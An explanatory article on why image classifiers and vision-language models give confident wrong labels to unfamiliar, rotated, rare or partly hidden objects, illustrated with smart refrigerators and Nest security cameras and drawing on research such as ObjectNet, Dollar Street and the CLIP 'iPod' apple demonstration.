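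The result is a problem for software that inspects only the final scores. The standard calibration method divides the logits by a fixed number, but the image can still reach the same score with more scaling. Raising the acceptance threshold also increases the scaling needed for the image to be accepted, but doesn't prevent it.

Unlike ReLU networks, some classifiers do not give high scores to images far from their training data. One example the researchers analysed is the radial basis function network, an older design in which each logit depends on the distance between the new image and stored training images. When the new image is far from all of them, the logits shrink towards zero and the scores become almost equal, so a classifier with four labels would give each about 0.25.

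Many newer networks use smoother functions than ReLU, and the proof doesn't automatically cover them. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a test of a network with GELU, a common smooth replacement. The network's output grew without levelling off in both directions, even though a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other.

Other design changes may matter more. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) reports that a single layer normalisation step, which rescales the numbers within a layer to a standard size, can stop a network's outputs from growing without limit. Vision transformers such as ViT-B/16 contain many of these steps, so their logits may be limited too, though even a modest limit can allow a score very close to 1. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) names ReLU as a core cause of overconfidence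 far from the training data, but also cites evidence that recent networks, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated.

### From unlimited inputs to real photographs

The theorem assumes that pixel values can grow without limit, but software commonly stores brightness as a number from 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. The effect matters for a household camera only if some of it still occurs within that range.

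The researchers tested this by multiplying the pixel values in each of 10,000 images of random noise until a network gave the image a score of 99.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small animal and vehicle pictures, the median multiplier was 8.1. Many of the resulting values were far above 1, the maximum allowed, so the researchers then lowered those values to 1. Even after this step, 99.9% of the images scored above 95%. The images were valid but very strange, since at a multiplier of 8.1 about seven-eighths of the values in a noise image end up at the maximum.

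Ordinary pictures of unfamiliar things better indicate what a product might do. The researchers ran several collections of such pictures through the same networks without any scaling or searching.

| Network trained on | Pictures tested | Average top score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New pictures from the same categories | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.74 |
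| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 0.83 |
| Handwritten digits | New digits | 0.99 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.82 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.65 |

The unfamiliar pictures scored lower on average, but the score doesn't reliably separate them from the familiar ones. A threshold that accepted 95% of the animals and vehicles would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. The letters look more like digits than the clothing does and got higher scores, although most of them had no correct label among the ten.

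The theorem is a weak explanation for the refrigerator's error with the bandage. A bandage under the refrigerator's light has pixel values in the same range as a carrot's, and they haven't been multiplied by eight. The theorem shows that a ReLU network's confidence has no built-in tendency to fall as images get stranger. It doesn't explain why a network would classify a particular strip of coloured plastic as a vegetable. To explain that, it is more useful to examine which features the two have in common.

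### Familiar features and missed novelty

According to the familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, a network's features mostly detect patterns that were useful for predicting its training labels. An unknown object usually activates fewer of these features, which lowers its highest logit. On this account, software that rejects objects whose highest logit is low is detecting the absence of familiar features, because the network has no feature that means "this is new".

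Researchers trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 categories. Pictures from those categories strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with six for pictures from the other four. In a separate experiment, they blurred the main object in each photograph to find which features depended on the object rather than its background. Across 857 photographs of things outside the label list, such as buses, cats and sofas, changes in the object features that normally support a label accounted for nearly all the variation in the highest logit.

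In the photographs with the highest logits, which are the most relevant to confident errors, the supporting features were even more active than in an average picture of the known category. This suggests that a smooth, brightly coloured, elongated bandage could get a high vegetable score because it has the colour and outline of a vegetable, while its other properties have little effect. This is a plausible but untested explanation of the refrigerator's error, if the classifier made it.

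The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a known object will make it look unknown. In the unblurred photographs, a randomly chosen known object had a higher top logit than a randomly chosen unknown one 67% of the time. After the researchers blurred the known objects, the figure fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from chance. A carrot half covered by a hand could therefore have a lower top logit than a fully visible bandage, and a rule based on logits could reject the carrot, which is known, and accept the bandage, which is not.

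Images that contain two objects pose another problem. If a bandaged hand is holding a carrot, the carrot activates all the usual features and the logit stays high, so nothing indicates that the bandage is there. The proposed solution is to find the objects first and score each separately, but in a refrigerator this only moves the problem to the detector, which must determine what counts as food.

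Training on more categories helped a network distinguish known pictures from unknown ones. The researchers trained one network on ten categories from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels, and another on the same ten plus 80 others. They tested both on ten categories neither had seen, using only the logits for the original ten. With the extra training categories, the chance that a known picture would score higher than an unknown one rose from 76% to 89%. A refrigerator maker might get a similar benefit from training on hands, toys and kitchen tools, even if the product never displays those labels.

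This evidence comes from small collections and older types of network, and it describes what lowers logits in general. *COSTARR* accepts much of this account but explains differently why novelty goes unnoticed. Under its "attenuation hypothesis", a network may well respond to unfamiliar properties, but the last layer discards most of that response when it computes a logit.

Suppose a carrot gives that layer feature values of 1.5 for orangeness, 1 for taper and 0 for woven texture. If the weights for the carrot label are 2, 1 and 0.01, the logit is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. An orange, tapering piece of cloth might have the same first two values and a very high 5 for woven texture. Its carrot logit is 4.05, slightly higher than the carrot's. The features responded strongly to the weave, but the tiny weight reduced its contribution to 0.05.

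In one ImageNet category examined in *COSTARR*, the average logit was 8.96 for pictures that belonged to the category and 8.14 for the unknown pictures that the network most confidently assigned to it. The paper's score, which also compares an image's features with the category average, separated the two groups more clearly, at 0.65 and 0.37. The comparison used the most confident unknowns, so it is weak evidence about typical ones. But it shows that evidence against a label can be present in a network yet barely affect the logit.

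The two accounts disagree about how unknown objects affect the overall size of the feature values. In experiments cited in support of the familiarity hypothesis, unknown objects produced smaller values than known ones. But *COSTARR* notes that another successful method depends on unknown objects producing larger values, and it finds no consistent pattern across networks and categories. A camera maker therefore can't assume that unknown objects will produce smaller values, or larger ones, in its own product.

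Both accounts suggest that the hardest unknown objects are those most like the known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which new categories that closely resemble the training categories tend to get the wrong label with high confidence. A parsnip shown to a classifier that has a label for carrots but not for parsnips is probably a more typical case than a bandage.

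### How high scores are on familiar images

A network's scores on unknown objects are easier to interpret alongside its scores on familiar ones. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured scores only on images from the categories the networks were trained on, as part of a study of how to stop competitors from copying a classifier through its published scores.

| Test collection | Labels | Median top score | Median lead over the runner-up, in logits |
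|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Above 0.99999 | 14.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.9996 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.994 | 5.5 |

With a lead of 14.4, softmax gives the top label about 1.8 million times the score of the next one. In the carrot example, a lead of 3 gave a ratio of only 20.

High scores on familiar images may be reasonable if a network is right about nearly all the images it scores at 0.99999. Ullah and Khojasteh describe the networks as severely overconfident, but a median score alone isn't enough to show that. The scores also varied widely. For 13.4% of the CIFAR-100 images, the top label led the second by less than one logit, so those images were close to getting a different label.

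Because the leads are so large, an unknown object can have a much smaller lead and still score highly. Suppose an unfamiliar object activates so few of the usual features that its lead is two-thirds smaller than the CIFAR-10 median. The lead is still 4.8, which with ten labels guarantees a score of at least 0.93. This example is calculated rather than measured, but it shows how the familiarity account can be right that logits fall even though the displayed score hardly changes. A product that rounded its scores to whole percentages would show 100% for more than half of the familiar CIFAR-10 images, and for many unfamiliar images with smaller leads.

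Ullah and Khojasteh attribute the extreme scores more to the quality of a network than to its number of labels, because their Tiny-ImageNet network scored higher than their CIFAR-100 network despite having twice as many labels. The Tiny-ImageNet network had also received much more prior training. The three networks differ in several ways at once, so the comparison at most suggests this explanation.

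### Training on synthetic unknowns

Ordinary training never rewards a network for spreading its scores evenly over the labels, but researchers can add images for which it does. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with smoothed noise and trained the network to give even scores for those images. In a stronger version, their program first altered each noise image slightly so that it got a high score, then trained the network on the altered image.

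For the CIFAR-10 network, the stronger version cut the average score on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26 without increasing errors on familiar pictures. But the score on CIFAR-100 pictures stayed at 0.76, and the score on classrooms rose from 0.74 to 0.75. Training with noise evidently does little to lower a network's scores on photographs that resemble its training pictures.

More recent methods are therefore designed to create unfamiliar images that lie close to the familiar ones. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible. The program compresses each training picture into a list of numbers. It then takes points spread through the space of such lists and assigns an equal share of them to each training picture.

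This divides the space into cells, one for each picture. A tiny movement across the border between two cells changes a point's destination. If the two destinations lie in very different directions, the program treats the meaning of an image at that border as ambiguous. It keeps the 10% of borders with the largest differences in direction, blends the compressed pictures on either side of each one, and turns each blend back into an image, which might combine parts of a dog and a truck. During training, these images make up half of each batch, and the classifier is trained to give every category the same score on them.

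| Network trained on | Unknown pictures | Average score, ordinary training | Average score, with blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| ImageNet | OpenImage-O, assorted photographs | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist, wildlife photographs | 0.36 | 0.31 |

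The improvement on house numbers is large, since 0.13 is close to 0.10, the lowest top score possible with ten labels. The improvement is smaller for pictures that resemble the training set, and the CIFAR-100 network became more confident about CIFAR-10 pictures. The gains were modest on ImageNet, the collection most like a real camera's input.

Tang and colleagues' method made more errors on familiar pictures, although they say it doesn't sacrifice accuracy. The error rate rose from 5.8% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10, from 23.0% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 23.9% to 26.4% on ImageNet. In a refrigerator, an increase like the one on ImageNet would mean two or three more wrong names per hundred ordinary foods, in exchange for lower confidence scores on unfamiliar objects that may rarely appear.

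The ImageNet network also became more confident about familiar pictures. Its average score rose from 0.80 to 0.89, while its accuracy fell to 74%. That gap of about 15 points is hard to reconcile with the paper's reported calibration error of 0.027, because that error can't be smaller than the gap between average score and accuracy. The lower scores on unknown pictures didn't make them much easier to reject. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures accepted 64% of the OpenImage-O pictures, compared with 67% before.

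*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) creates artificial lists of features without making images. It starts from the average for a category and moves in directions in which real examples hardly vary. For carrots, this might mean keeping the usual range of sizes and shades but changing a property that is nearly the same in every carrot. The program chooses the distance so that each artificial example is stranger than 95% to 99% of a set of real examples. Closer examples would be hard to distinguish from real carrots, and more distant ones would be too easy to teach the network much. Training then pushes apart the overall logit levels of real and artificial examples, which uses information that softmax discards.

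They argue that researchers have relied too heavily on easy tests, such as giving an animal classifier pictures of industrial objects, and report that their method outperforms earlier ones on unknown categories from the same field as the known ones. Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, address a related problem. An unusual image may be useless for training because it has turned into a good example of another category or a meaningless smear. Their program also uses a form of optimal transport, here to measure how poorly the training examples support a candidate image, and it accepts a poorly supported candidate only if it stays close enough to its original category. Applied to food, this would favour an odd, carrot-like root over a blur or a tomato. Such an image might help a classifier avoid a confident answer when shown a parsnip, but it is much less clear that it would help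 with a bandage on someone's finger.

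## Tests with unusual views, niche products and partial labels

A classifier with no label for parsnips cannot name one correctly. Even with a label for carrots, it may misname a carrot if a camera above the shelf sees only the round end. Researchers have tested such cases by photographing familiar objects at odd angles and in unfamiliar homes, and by changing the text or small details on them. Most of these tests record how often the software gives a wrong name, but not how high its confidence score was when it did.

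### Household objects at odd angles

Training collections consist largely of photographs that people chose to share online. A chair in these photographs usually stands upright in a room where chairs are expected. To remove such regularities, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 people to photograph objects in their own homes for *ObjectNet*. A phone app specified the room, the camera position (above the object, at 45 degrees or to the side) and one of 50 rotations for the object. The app never showed an example of the object, so that people wouldn't look for a typical one.

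The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 pictures, covering 313 kinds of object, including Band-Aids. Many people who didn't own an object had photographed a picture of one on a screen. The researchers removed these photos because software recognises them very easily.

ImageNet has labels for 113 of the 313 kinds. Six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on those kinds than on ImageNet's own pictures of the same things. ResNet-152, a widely used network, named 29% of the objects correctly. In a small pilot, seven people who listed the objects in each picture were correct about 95% of the time.

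The random assignments let the researchers estimate how much each condition affected accuracy. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera positions. These figures are probably somewhat too high because the researchers ranked the conditions separately for each kind of object before averaging. With only about 160 pictures of each kind, some conditions would rank higher by chance. Still, when they kept only the favourable conditions, accuracy mostly returned to its ImageNet level.

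Accuracy varied widely by object. ResNet-152 recognised 60% to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of plates, pitchers and French presses.

Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures of each object raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, a gain of 10 points, whereas eight pictures typically add about 37 points on other collections. With 64 pictures of each object, accuracy reached 50%. Retraining the last layer changes only the weights that turn features into logits, so it can't help if the features fail to register a carrot seen end-on. A refrigerator maker might do better by retraining the whole network, which the researchers did not try.

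Objects are particularly hard to identify from above. For *Object Recognition under Multifarious Conditions*, Temel, Lee and AlRegib (2019) photographed objects from the front, back, sides and top, and sent the pictures to Amazon's and Microsoft's recognition services. Both services did best with the front view and worst with the overhead view, which hides many of an object's characteristic features. The camera used mattered less than the angle or the background.

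Those services are long out of date, and the comparison used only 23 objects. But better software cannot recover details that a picture taken from above doesn't show.

### How much of the drop comes from clutter

The networks in the ObjectNet study are designed to label one main object, but a photograph of a banana in a real kitchen may also contain a toaster and a mug. If the network outputs "toaster", the test counts an error even though the picture contains a toaster. Borji (2021) argued in *Contemplating real-world object classification* that the original study had therefore confused finding an object with naming it.

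To separate the two, Borji drew a box around the target object in all 18,574 pictures from the shared categories and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than in the original study and 20 to 30 points higher than in Borji's own runs on the full pictures. The second gain is larger because Borji's full-picture runs, done without the original code, scored lower than the published ones. Bananas showed the clearest improvement, with accuracy rising from 26.88% to 70.3%.

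Cropping did not remove the gap. Borji estimated in an earlier version of the analysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), that at least 15 points would remain even if cropping added 30 points to the best published result. ImageNet's pictures can be cluttered too. Kisel and colleagues found that 37.9% of those they rechecked had more than one correct label. Clutter explains a good part of the original drop, but unusual angles and unusual examples of an object must account for much of the rest.

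A refrigerator that locates each food before naming it works more like Borji's test than the original. But Borji knew what each object was before drawing the box, whereas the refrigerator's software has to find the edges of something it hasn't yet identified. Accuracy on hand-drawn boxes is therefore likely to be higher than the accuracy of a product that draws its own.

While drawing the boxes, Borji also noticed problems that cropping can't fix. Hands covered parts of many objects, some pictures were very dim, and a few had the wrong label. One pet food container was recognisable only from the words on it.

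### Scores since 2025

The networks in those studies are now mainly of historical interest. *Perception Encoder* (2025) presents a family of Meta models trained on 5.4 billion captioned images. These models classify a picture by comparing it with the name of each label and picking the closest match, so they need no special training on the test's categories. The paper also includes results for SigLIP 2, a rival family from Google.

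| Model | Size of image network (parameters) | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared labels | ObjectNet, all 313 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder B | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| Perception Encoder L | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |

The largest models score higher on the labels ObjectNet shares with ImageNet than on ImageNet itself, so the 40-point gap has disappeared by this measure. The comparison makes the models look better than they are, because picking one of 113 names is easier than picking one of ImageNet's 1,000. With all 313 ObjectNet names, Perception Encoder G still gets about one object in five wrong.

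The smallest Perception Encoder is more relevant to an appliance that recognises food on its own processor. It scores 7 points lower than the largest on ImageNet but almost 21 points lower on the full ObjectNet. A maker who chose a small network by its ImageNet score would badly underestimate how much accuracy it loses on photos taken from odd angles and in ordinary rooms.

A network can also score well on ObjectNet without training on captions. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network that learned its features from images alone. The network came close to Perception Encoder on ObjectNet and scored 13 points higher than its predecessor.

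Progress has been less even among embedding models, which convert pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers and are often used for search. *MoEMB* (2026) reports that UME-R1 scored 80.4% on ImageNet but only 42.3% on ObjectNet, while Embed-RL scored 79.5% and 75.4%. Judged on ImageNet alone, the two models would seem equally good. Newer models aren't always better on ObjectNet either. The larger model in *See the Answer, Learn to Embed* (2026), published in November, had the best average across 78 tasks in the paper's comparison but scored 68.6% on ObjectNet, below several older competitors.

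### Objects turned on their side

ObjectNet varies the room, the angle and the individual object together. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, isolated the effect of rotation. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object on a blank background, both upright and randomly rotated, and had people and software choose between two names for each image. The wrong name was one that EfficientNet, a strong image classifier, had rated as plausible.

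Four of the five other classifiers tested made no mistakes on the upright objects. On the rotated ones, the best of the five was right 70.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People scored 98.9%. When people saw the picture for a fraction of a second, their accuracy on rotated objects dropped towards that of the networks, which suggests that people need extra time to recognise an object from an unusual view.

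The researchers deliberately included rotations that fooled EfficientNet, which could have made the test unfair to similar networks. But even on the rotations that EfficientNet recognised, the best of the other classifiers reached only 82%, while people were almost perfect.

Among the vision-language models, 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Claude did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, whereas Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%. Samsung's refrigerators now use a later version of Gemini, so this result is mildly encouraging for recognizing food lying on its side. However, the models only had to choose between two names, which is much easier than naming a food from scratch, and the test objects had no hand in front of them.

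More recent evidence suggests that rotation alone is becoming less of a problem. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports that current models can recognise a visibly rotated image but can't reliably predict how an upright image would look if rotated. A refrigerator mostly needs the first ability, for example to read an upside-down lid. Some models still struggle to recognise rotated images. Mithila's master's thesis, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), found that Gemma-3, an openly available model from Google, mistook a person in a rotated photograph for an animal. The thesis used only a handful of pictures, so it can't show how often this happens.

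### Soap that six systems called food

An object can also be unfamiliar because the software was trained mostly on examples from other countries. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested five commercial recognition services and one research network on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday things from 264 homes in 54 countries. Each photograph comes with the household's income, adjusted for local prices.

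All six systems labeled a bar of soap from a home in Nepal "food", and Microsoft's added "cheese" and "bread". The systems did better, though not perfectly, with a bottle of liquid soap in a British bathroom. Most named the sink or other bathroom fittings, and IBM's labels included "soap dispenser". Several systems labeled spices from a home in the Philippines as a bottle of beer.

On average, accuracy was about 10 points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. DeVries and colleagues counted an answer as correct if annotators in the United States judged that any of a system's first five labels matched. A refrigerator that displays only one name would have a higher error rate than they reported.

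DeVries and colleagues traced the gap partly to the training pictures. Popular collections contain few scenes from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers generally found pictures by searching in English. When the researchers searched a photo-sharing site for the same thing in English and in Hindi, the results looked clearly different.

Part of the gap comes from the test itself. Some Dollar Street labels describe what an object is for, so "refrigerator" can mean a pot that a family uses to keep things cool. A classifier can't be expected to infer that label from the picture alone. Such labels may be more common for poorer homes.

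A later study, *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), found that the most distinctive differences between pet food in Asia and in the Americas were colour, texture and pattern. For kitchen sinks in rich and poor homes, they were shape, pose and background. The sinks combine an unfamiliar design with the unusual views and settings that ObjectNet tests, while the pet food may differ mainly in its packaging.

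Models have improved on Dollar Street since 2019, but increasing model size helps less there than it does with odd angles. *Perception Encoder* also reports scores on 58 of Dollar Street's categories, with a single answer for each picture.

| Model family | Smallest model, Dollar Street | Largest model, Dollar Street | Gain on Dollar Street | Gain on all 313 ObjectNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
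| Perception Encoder | 52.1% | 62.3% | 10.2 points | 20.7 points |
| SigLIP 2 | 55.9% | 59.3% | 3.4 points | 19.0 points |

One plausible reason is that a larger network learns more from its training pictures but can't make up for missing ones. Imprecise labels such as the cooling pot may also limit any model's score. These results don't separate rich homes from poor ones, so they don't show whether the income gap has narrowed.

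### Products that rarely appear in training data

The soap example suggests that a model recognises best what appeared often in its training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in the captions and pictures of five large training collections, then compared the counts with the accuracy of models trained on those collections.

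Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples was multiplied by ten. It is approximately a + b × log₁₀(n), where n is the number of training examples of the concept, and a and b depend on the model and the test. For example, if a model recognises 40% of the pictures of a product with 1,000 training examples and 50% for a product with 10,000, it would need 100,000 examples of a product to reach 60% and a million to reach 70%.

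This puts niche foods at a disadvantage. In that example, the first 9,000 additional pictures add 10 points, but the next 10 points take another 90,000, and there are unlikely to be that many pictures of a small dairy's cheese. A well-known brand can also lose some of its advantage when the maker redesigns the package, because most of the training pictures then show the old design.

The relationship is an average over many concepts. It doesn't prove that frequency alone causes the difference, since rare things may also be harder to tell apart. Perception Encoder G, for example, recognises 96.9% of pictures in a collection of 101 common dishes but 41.1% in one covering thousands of plant and animal species. Many of those species are rare online, but the model also has far more options to choose from, and many of the species look alike.

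The content of the training data matters more than the amount. SigLIP 2 was trained on about 10 billion images, nearly twice as many as Perception Encoder, but its largest model scored 31.5% on the same species. The two families also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Security cameras also have trouble with rare animals, and the next section describes Australian examples.

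Supermarket products present both difficulties, because a rare product often stands next to a common one in almost the same package. Kisel and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell by 10 to 15 points when they replaced random wrong answers with names that a classifier tends to confuse with the right one. Their pictures came from ImageNet, not a supermarket, but "natural yoghurt" and "Greek-style yoghurt" are surely closer than many of the pairs they used.

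When a model mislabels a rare product, it will probably give it the name of a common product that looks similar, so the error will be hard to spot.

A model can identify a jar of sauce it has never seen by reading the label, because it has seen the letters of the alphabet many times. This might be how Samsung's refrigerator named the can of shallot sauce. The method works for any product whose name is in view, but it fails when the words are hidden or refer to something else.

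### An apple with a note that read "iPod"

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) includes a well-known demonstration of how text can mislead CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and a forerunner of Perception Encoder. When the researchers showed CLIP a Granny Smith apple, it gave the label "Granny Smith" a score of 85.6%. After they stuck a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" on the apple, CLIP gave "iPod" 99.7% and "Granny Smith" 0.1%, although most of the apple was still visible.

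This was a confident error in both senses of the term. CLIP measures how well the picture matches each label. It learned from captioned pictures, and captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture, so a picture of the word "iPod" matches the label "iPod" well. CLIP then applied softmax to the match results, which turned that label's lead over the others into a score near 1.

The trick works only if one of the available labels matches the note. If the list had contained only fruit, the word "iPod" would have matched no label, though it might still have changed the scores less predictably. A refrigerator that can choose from only 37 foods is therefore partly protected. A vision-language model is less protected because it can output any word it reads.

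Relying on text is usually sensible with packaged food. The words on a yoghurt tub identify its contents better than its shape does, and a model that ignored them would be much worse at naming groceries. But the words mislead the model when people reuse the packaging, for example by filling a clean yoghurt tub with soup. A person who hadn't filled the tub would make the same mistake.

Newer models can often detect contradictions between text and pictures, at least when asked to look for them. *CLASH* (2025) tests this ability. With animals, GPT-5 found the contradiction 97.32% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.65%. Both did worst with household items, at about 78%. The test doesn't directly repeat the apple experiment, because its texts accompany the pictures and aren't printed on the objects. It also gives no reason to think that a model would report a contradiction when a product only prompts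 it to name the food.

Incomplete text is harder to notice than contradictory text. The note on the apple conflicts with the apple, so a model could detect the mismatch by comparing the two. If a hand covers the word "alternative" on a tub of "yoghurt alternative", the remaining word still fits the tub, and only the position of the hand might show that something is missing. A model could then read all the visible text correctly and still misidentify the product.

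### Five-legged animals and four-stripe shoes

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by relying on how an object usually looks and missing what is in the picture. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, edited pictures of familiar things and asked models to count the parts. For instance, they added a third leg to a bird, a fifth leg to a mammal and a fourth stripe to a shoe design known for having three.

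The five models tested counted the legs correctly in 2.12% of the altered animal pictures, and in 1.01% of the bird pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the legs in every animal picture. It answered correctly for 5.8% of the altered shoe logos, none of the car logos and 10.4% of the flags, on which the researchers had changed the number of stars or stripes.

Difficulty making out the legs could explain some of these errors. Bird legs are thin, and the researchers suggest that this may be why birds were harder than mammals. But a model that miscounted at random would sometimes arrive at five legs by chance, so an accuracy close to zero makes more sense if the models usually gave the animal's normal number of legs. That answer is right for almost every ordinary photograph, so a test with unedited pictures would rarely reveal the problem.

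The models recognised the animals, and this probably contributed to their wrong counts, because they associated each animal with its usual number of legs. Food labels could cause similar errors, since two products often differ by a small detail on a familiar design. A model that recognises the design of a popular cola might supply its usual name and miss the words "caffeine free". None of these experiments used groceries, though, and models may be better at reading an unexpected word than at counting an unexpected leg.

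Later work has similar findings but also relies on older models. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on pictures that defy common sense. The models had particular trouble classifying objects that don't normally belong in the scene. Even on questions about an object's colour, most models were right only about 30% of the time. Models have advanced considerably since then, so these figures can't be used as error rates for a refrigerator sold at the end of 2026.

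The rest of the scene can also influence how a model labels an object. In one example from *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), a review of ten years of image-describing models, a Gemini model mistook a lamp for a second gun. The first gun may have made that error more likely, though a single example can't establish this. The review also found that recognition errors had decreased over the decade.

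The strongest expectation for a camera inside a refrigerator is that everything in view is food. This is usually correct and helps a model tell a lemon from a tennis ball, but it would push the model towards the wrong answer for a bandage.

### A tub with half its name covered

Suppose someone puts away a tub of strawberry soya dessert. The camera points down at a round white lid, and the person's hand covers everything except the word "strawberry". The experiments suggest that different software would record different wrong products.

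The overhead view hides the tub's height and the print on its side, so a small classifier that doesn't read text sees only a pale circle and might label it as some other round, white food. The ObjectNet results for small models suggest that this view will hurt a network in an appliance more than its ImageNet score would indicate. Software that crops the picture too closely could also cut off words that the hand had left visible.

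A model like CLIP whose labels include strawberries might list the fruit, as CLIP did with the iPod. It could give the fruit a very high score because the printed word matches the label and many such lids also have a picture of strawberries. A system that copies text would list "Strawberry", which is accurate but doesn't identify the product. Copying text is closest to what the refrigerator did with the imitation cream cheese.

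A vision-language model that relies on expectations would probably complete the name as "strawberry yoghurt". The frequency results and the results with altered animals both suggest this answer, because yoghurt is the most common product in such tubs and soya dessert appears less often in training pictures. The guess would be wrong more often in a country where strawberry desserts in tubs are rarely yoghurt, but the Dollar Street results give some reason to expect that models would still make it.

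A test of these predictions could cover the same part of the name on a few dozen common and rare products and record which kind of entry appears. "Strawberry" would look unfinished to the list's owner, but "Strawberry yoghurt" is a complete and believable name, so a person avoiding milk, or looking for it, would be least likely to question that entry.

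## Security cameras that describe events in sentences

Google's Nest security cameras and doorbells have a harder task than the refrigerator, which only has to name each food. Their software tries to describe each event the camera records in a sentence. The feature arrived in October 2025 as part of Gemini for Home, and its sentences replace alerts such as "animal detected". The Gemini models that write them are vision-language models, with no fixed list of labels. Google's *Your smart home is getting smarter, with help from Gemini* gives "the dog is digging in the garden" as its example of the improvement.

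The older "Animal detected" alert was less useful than a sentence but harder to get wrong, because it is correct for a dog, a cat or a raccoon. A sentence that describes what a dog is doing is wrong if the animal is a cat, or if the dog is actually just lying there.

### From a clip to a search result

A camera records an event when it detects motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle. Gemini then writes a short description of the clip and a longer one, as Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* explains. The owner may first get the alert "Person seen", which soon changes to something like "Person rides bike outside". Every evening the app adds a summary of the day, called a Home Brief. Owners can also use Ask Home to search old recordings with questions such as "Did something eat my plants?" All of this requires a subscription, which cost $20 a month at launch, according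 to 9to5Google.

Suppose the software mistakes a cat for a raccoon in one clip. The table follows that invented error through the later stages.

| Stage | If the noun is right | If the noun is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Description and alert | "Cat walks across patio" | "Raccoon walks across patio" |
| Home Brief | Mentions the cat | Mentions a raccoon |
| Search: "When did the cat come home?" | Finds the clip | May miss the clip |
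| Search: "Was there a raccoon?" | Finds nothing | Finds a clip of the cat |

The missed search is probably the hardest of these errors to notice, because the app shows no wrong word that the owner could question.

Google doesn't explain whether Home Brief and Ask Home use only the written descriptions or also analyze the video again. 9to5Google found the same kinds of mistake in Home Brief as in the alerts, which could happen with either design. An illustration in Google's online store suggests that search uses more than the short label. When the user asks how the dog got out, the app answers that it jumped out of a wooden pen in a room with paintings and a plant, but the clip's label reads only "Dog moves toward playpen". The extra details could come from the longer description or from analyzing the video again, which might correct an earlier mistake or add another.

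Owners can check a description against the recording. Alerts have included a still image and a short animation since June 2025, according to Google's release notes for its Home app (Google, 2026). Since June 2026, owners in every supported country have also been able to ask a smart speaker, which has no screen, what happened at home that day. They can then hear a cat described as a raccoon without seeing the footage.

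### What the descriptions got wrong

A reviewer at 9to5Google used the features for about two weeks in autumn 2025. The software recognised the chicken that the reviewer was cooking and the make and model of both family cars, although it sometimes described a blue car as grey. It also reported that the reviewer had loaded a bicycle into the car, but the object was a disc golf cart and the reviewer hadn't loaded it. When the reviewer's wife took out the rubbish, the software reported that she was placing a package on the porch. When it described someone using a leaf blower, it started calling the tool a rake halfway through.

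Each of these sentences describes a common activity at home. The experiments with altered animals suggested that models tend to describe what is typical, and people on porches often do carry packages. This could explain the error about the rubbish, but nobody has tested it on camera footage. In the leaf blower example, two descriptions of the same activity disagreed, so software that compared neighbouring clips could have found the error without a confidence score.

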